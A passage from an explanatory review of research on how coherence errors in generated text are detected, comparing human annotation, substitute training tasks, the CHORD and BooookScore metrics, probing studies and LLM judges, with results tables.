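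Even these averages don't isolate the harm one error does, because errors occur together. A story with one irrelevant sentence may also have three cohesion errors, and raters sometimes gave both kinds of reason for the same sentence. To measure the harm, researchers would need to add one error to an otherwise unchanged story and have different people rate the two versions.

Readers also don't always prefer the text with fewer errors. Chang and colleagues had their proofreaders compare pairs of GPT-4 summaries of the same book, one produced by hierarchical merging and the other by incremental updating. Hierarchical merging had produced far fewer errors, but the proofreaders preferred its summaries overall in only 54 percent of cases, against 44 percent for incremental updating. They preferred the level of detail in the incremental summaries in 83 percent of cases, and some valued detail more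 than coherence.

### Substitute tasks for programs

Having people mark coherence errors is expensive. Marking the 200 summaries in the BooookScore study cost $3,000 and took about 100 hours. Researchers have therefore often trained and tested programs on substitute tasks, for which a computer can generate any number of examples from well-written texts.

In **sentence reordering**, the program has to restore the order of a text's shuffled sentences or tell the shuffled version from the original. In **intruder detection**, it has to find a sentence inserted from another document.

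Sentence reordering and intruder detection both reward skills that matter for coherence. A program can learn that "Finally" rarely opens a text and that a name usually comes before the pronoun that refers to it. But it can learn this without checking whether the sentences contradict each other. "Vera sold her only car in May and never bought another. In June she drove her car to the coast" is in its original order, so it would count as a good text in a reordering task. An intruder from another document usually changes the subject abruptly, so it is a poor stand-in for gradual drift or a missing cause.

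SNaC tested whether artificial errors can replace human annotations as training data. It made two training sets from human-written summaries. For one, it deleted the sentence that first mentioned a person or thing. For the other, it replaced the next sentence with a later one from the same summary. It then trained T5-Large, a small language model by current standards, on each set. Both versions detected incoherent sentences better than a method based on GPT-2's probabilities, but a version trained on about 4,200 human-annotated sentences did better still.

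The researchers also trained T5-Large to name the type of error. They compared it with a single crowd worker, using the combined marks of two other workers as the standard:

| Error | Precision, program | Recall, program | Precision, worker | Recall, worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New character | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Abrupt transition | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Missing reference | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

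The program found more of the errors than the worker did, but the errors it flagged were less often real, and its F1 was about the same. Both found only about a fifth of the missing references. The program was worse than people at finding inconsistencies, probably because the training data contained few.

### A model trained on Reinhart's conditions

Instead of relying on one substitute task, Maimon and Tsarfaty chose five that together cover all of Reinhart's conditions:

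- **Sentence reordering**, for cohesion and consistency.
- **Recognizing discourse relations**, for cohesion. Given "John worked all night. He slept all day today", the program should infer a link such as "so".
- **Linking noun phrases**, also for cohesion. The program decides which preposition, if any, connects two phrases, such as a birth and the country it took place in.
- **Natural language inference**, for consistency. The program decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
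- **Finding an irrelevant sentence** in a paragraph, for relevance.

T5-Large was trained on all five tasks and then on human coherence scores. The table gives the percentage of texts whose score the model predicted correctly. CoheSentia has five possible scores. The other collection, which consists of emails, online answers and reviews written by people, has three.

| Earlier training | CoheSentia | Human texts |
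|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 56.3 |
| Three tasks unrelated to coherence | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| The five tasks | 62.3 | 76.4 |

Training on the unrelated tasks, which were translation, finding names and labeling parts of speech, hardly helped, so the gain didn't come from more training alone. It is also too large to be an accident of the CoheSentia test set, which had only 75 stories. The gain also carried over between the two collections. A model trained on the five tasks and on scores for the human texts predicted 59.5 percent of CoheSentia's scores correctly.

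Maimon and Tsarfaty also trained the model to judge whether a new sentence breaks each condition. Training on the five tasks raised F1 from 61.5 to 79.4 for consistency and from 48.8 to 73.7 for relevance. F1 for cohesion rose only from 80.7 to 83.1, although three of the tasks were meant to teach cohesion. The model was apparently already good at cohesion and had more room to improve on the other two.

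All the texts were short, averaging about 150 tokens, and accuracy fell as they got longer, so the results don't show that the method would find a contradiction between two chapters.

General-purpose models also had trouble judging whole texts. In the CoheSentia study, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 72 for recognizing whether a sentence was coherent, but 24 for predicting a story's coherence score, hardly better than guessing among the five possible scores.

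### BooookScore's automatic metric

Chang and colleagues avoided training by giving GPT-4 instructions. The prompt contains definitions of their eight error types and two example summaries with marks on 42 sentences. For each sentence in a new summary, GPT-4 receives the whole summary and either reports no confusion or writes a question and names an error type. The score for a summary S with n sentences is

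BooookScore(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ [no error found in sentence i],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The metric counts sentences instead of errors because GPT-4 and the proofreaders sometimes asked several questions about a single problem.

The proofreaders checked the marks in summaries they hadn't annotated, deciding whether each marked passage was confusing. They accepted 78.2 percent of GPT-4's marks and 79.7 percent of those made by people, which suggests that GPT-4's marks were about as good as a proofreader's. But both figures may be too high, because each mark came with a question, and a reader may accept a sensible question about a passage that wouldn't otherwise have confused them.

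Average scores were also similar, whether they came from people's marks or GPT-4's:

| Method of summarizing | From people's marks | From GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental updating | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| Hierarchical merging | 89.4 | 90.8 |

These averages support using the metric to compare systems, but they don't show that GPT-4 and the proofreaders found the same errors. If people mark the first ten sentences of a hundred and a program marks the next ten, both scores are 90 even though they marked none of the same sentences. GPT-4 reported more omissions than people did, and fewer duplications and language errors. Chang and colleagues didn't measure recall, which would have required a list of all the errors in each summary.

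GPT-4's marks were noticeably less precise when the prompt left out the definitions and examples. When it annotated a whole summary at once, it generated too many trivial questions.

### Planted damage and a paraphrase control

A program that reacts to errors may also react to harmless changes in wording. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, from September 2026, tests for this. Its researchers took 500 passages that people had written and damaged them in nine ways:

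- They contradicted an earlier statement, reversed a cause and its effect, broke a transition or introduced an unrelated topic.
- They reordered sentences, shuffled words or repeated sentences.
- They replaced sentences with text from other documents or from diffusion language models.

The control was a paraphrase of the same passages that kept their meaning. A measure detects a kind of damage only if the damage changes its score significantly more than the paraphrase does.

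The researchers' own measure, CHORD, compares collections of texts in three steps:

1. It places each passage in a prompt that asks for a one-word description of its coherence and the order of its ideas.
2. It doesn't use the model's answer. It records the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which for the main model, Qwen3.5-27B, is a list of 5,120 numbers.
3. It calculates how far the lists for the tested texts (g) are from those for a collection of human texts (r).

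The distance in the third step is

mean k(g, g′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 × mean k(g, r),

where k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for similar lists and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets the scale. If the two collections are alike, the three terms nearly cancel.

The table shows how much the heaviest level of each of five kinds of damage changed five measures. The unit is each measure's normal variation between two sets of human texts, so a value near 0 means the damage had almost no effect on that measure.

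| Measure | Causal reversal | Contradiction | Topic drift | Broken transition | Repetition | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 62.4 | 1.4 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 23.1 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 56.5 | 27.3 |
| MiniLM distance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 33.3 | 18.9 | −0.3 |
| CHORD | 25.6 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 331 | 857 | 6.0 |
| LLM judge | 9.5 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 26.0 | 42.6 | 0.3 |

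Perplexity did not detect contradictions or causal reversals, because a sentence can contradict an earlier one in predictable words. MAUVE, an older measure that also compares collections of texts, reacted as strongly to paraphrases as to contradictions. Without the paraphrase control, it would have seemed to detect contradictions well. The MiniLM distance, which uses general-purpose representations of meaning, detected drift and broken transitions but not contradictions or reversals.

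CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage, and so did an LLM judge that used the same Qwen3.5-27B and scored each passage from 0 to 10. CHORD's figures are larger, but it also reacted more to paraphrases, so it isn't necessarily the better detector. The judge has the practical advantage of scoring each passage, whereas CHORD can only detect whether a collection as a whole differs from human writing.

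The researchers consider contradictions and causal reversals the hardest kinds of damage to detect. CHORD sometimes missed them when it used smaller models, although for the main version contradictions were about as hard to detect as drift. The ranking also depends on how severe the planted damage was. The example of a broken transition adds a claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which is easy to notice, whereas the example of a causal reversal changes "opt out" to "opt in", which may not make the passage incoherent.

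CHORD also ranked eight versions of GPT-2 almost exactly as human judges had ranked them for making sense, with a correlation of 0.98. But a measure based on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.93 without detecting any contradictions or reversals, so ranking old models in the right order evidently doesn't require finding these errors.

### Pairs of stories with one inconsistency

Psychologists who study reading have long used pairs of stories that are identical except for one passage. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues gave such pairs to language models in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026). In one version Mary doesn't care what she eats, and in the other she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. She then orders a cheeseburger in both. They used 18 pairs from earlier research and seven new ones.

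The researchers asked six open models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use a model's internal state to distinguish the two versions. One set of probes used the state right after the critical sentence, and the other used the state at the end of the story.

| Model | Rating, coherent version | Rating, incoherent version | Probe after sentence | Probe at end |
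|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 94% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 | 84% | 63% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 | 85% | 60% |

Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B rated the incoherent versions more than a point lower than the coherent ones. Probes of the models' internal states did much better, especially right after the critical sentence, so those states contained information that the ratings didn't reflect. Reasoning before answering didn't reliably fix the problem. Qwen3 8B sometimes criticized harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

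The probes may have detected surprise instead of incoherence. In a third version of the story, someone has mistaken Mary for a vegetarian, so the cheeseburger makes sense. Probes could hardly distinguish this version from the incoherent one. Their accuracies were between 41 and 64 percent, and guessing would give 50.

The models were also more sensitive to events that didn't fit the setting, such as a rainstorm in a desert, than to behavior that didn't fit a character. People's reading times showed no such difference. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely more on general knowledge than on what the story has established.

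Perplexity worked better here than in the CHORD tests. The critical sentence was usually less predictable in the incoherent version, and this difference separated the two versions with 69 to 88 percent accuracy. But unlike someone checking an ordinary text, the researchers knew which sentence to measure and had a matching story for comparison.

The low sensitivity of the ratings is harder to interpret. A story in which a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger leaves her choice unexplained but doesn't contradict itself, and it sometimes rains in deserts, so a rating of 6 is not clearly wrong. The human data are reading times, so they don't show how people would have rated the same stories. The study also left out proprietary models, because the probes need access to a model's internal state.

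### Tests of newer detectors

Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two LLM judges with experts on 320 news summaries from SummEval. For coherence, which SummEval defines as good organization, agreement with the experts (alpha) was 0.50 for Gemma-3 and 0.59 for Qwen-3.5. For fluency, alpha was negative for both, so they disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. The prompt may partly explain this, since it called for text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. Hu and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to confuse criteria, so the moderate agreement on coherence may partly reflect other qualities.

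Success at detecting particular errors depends heavily on how obvious the errors are. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found all 120 conspicuous contradictions that Wan and Chen planted in long stories and put 119 of them in the right category.

Ordinary stories are a harder test because real errors are rare. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared an automatic ConStory-Bench judge with human readers on 36 stories. In their final labels, the readers marked five errors. The judge found four of them and raised four false alarms, for a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80. Five errors are too few for a reliable rate, but this precision is well below the 0.884 that the checker in *Lost in Stories* reached on stories with many planted errors.

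*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano and two Gemini 2.5 models on research papers about microbes and cancer. The models missed most of the contradictions that a human reader had found. All four missed one paper's conflicting statements about which mice were used. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found some contradictions that the human reader had missed. In seven cases, a model reported a contradiction that wasn't there or misread the text. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the figures for a subgroup didn't add up, although the same answer showed that they did.

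*LongNovel* (2026) ran a related test of faithfulness, in which models had to find errors in summaries of novels with the novel itself in the prompt. GPT-5.2-chat found only 36 percent of the errors about time. Most models did better when the summary came after the novel in the prompt rather than before it. Newer models have since succeeded the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models in these tests, so the results may underestimate what the best detectors can now do.
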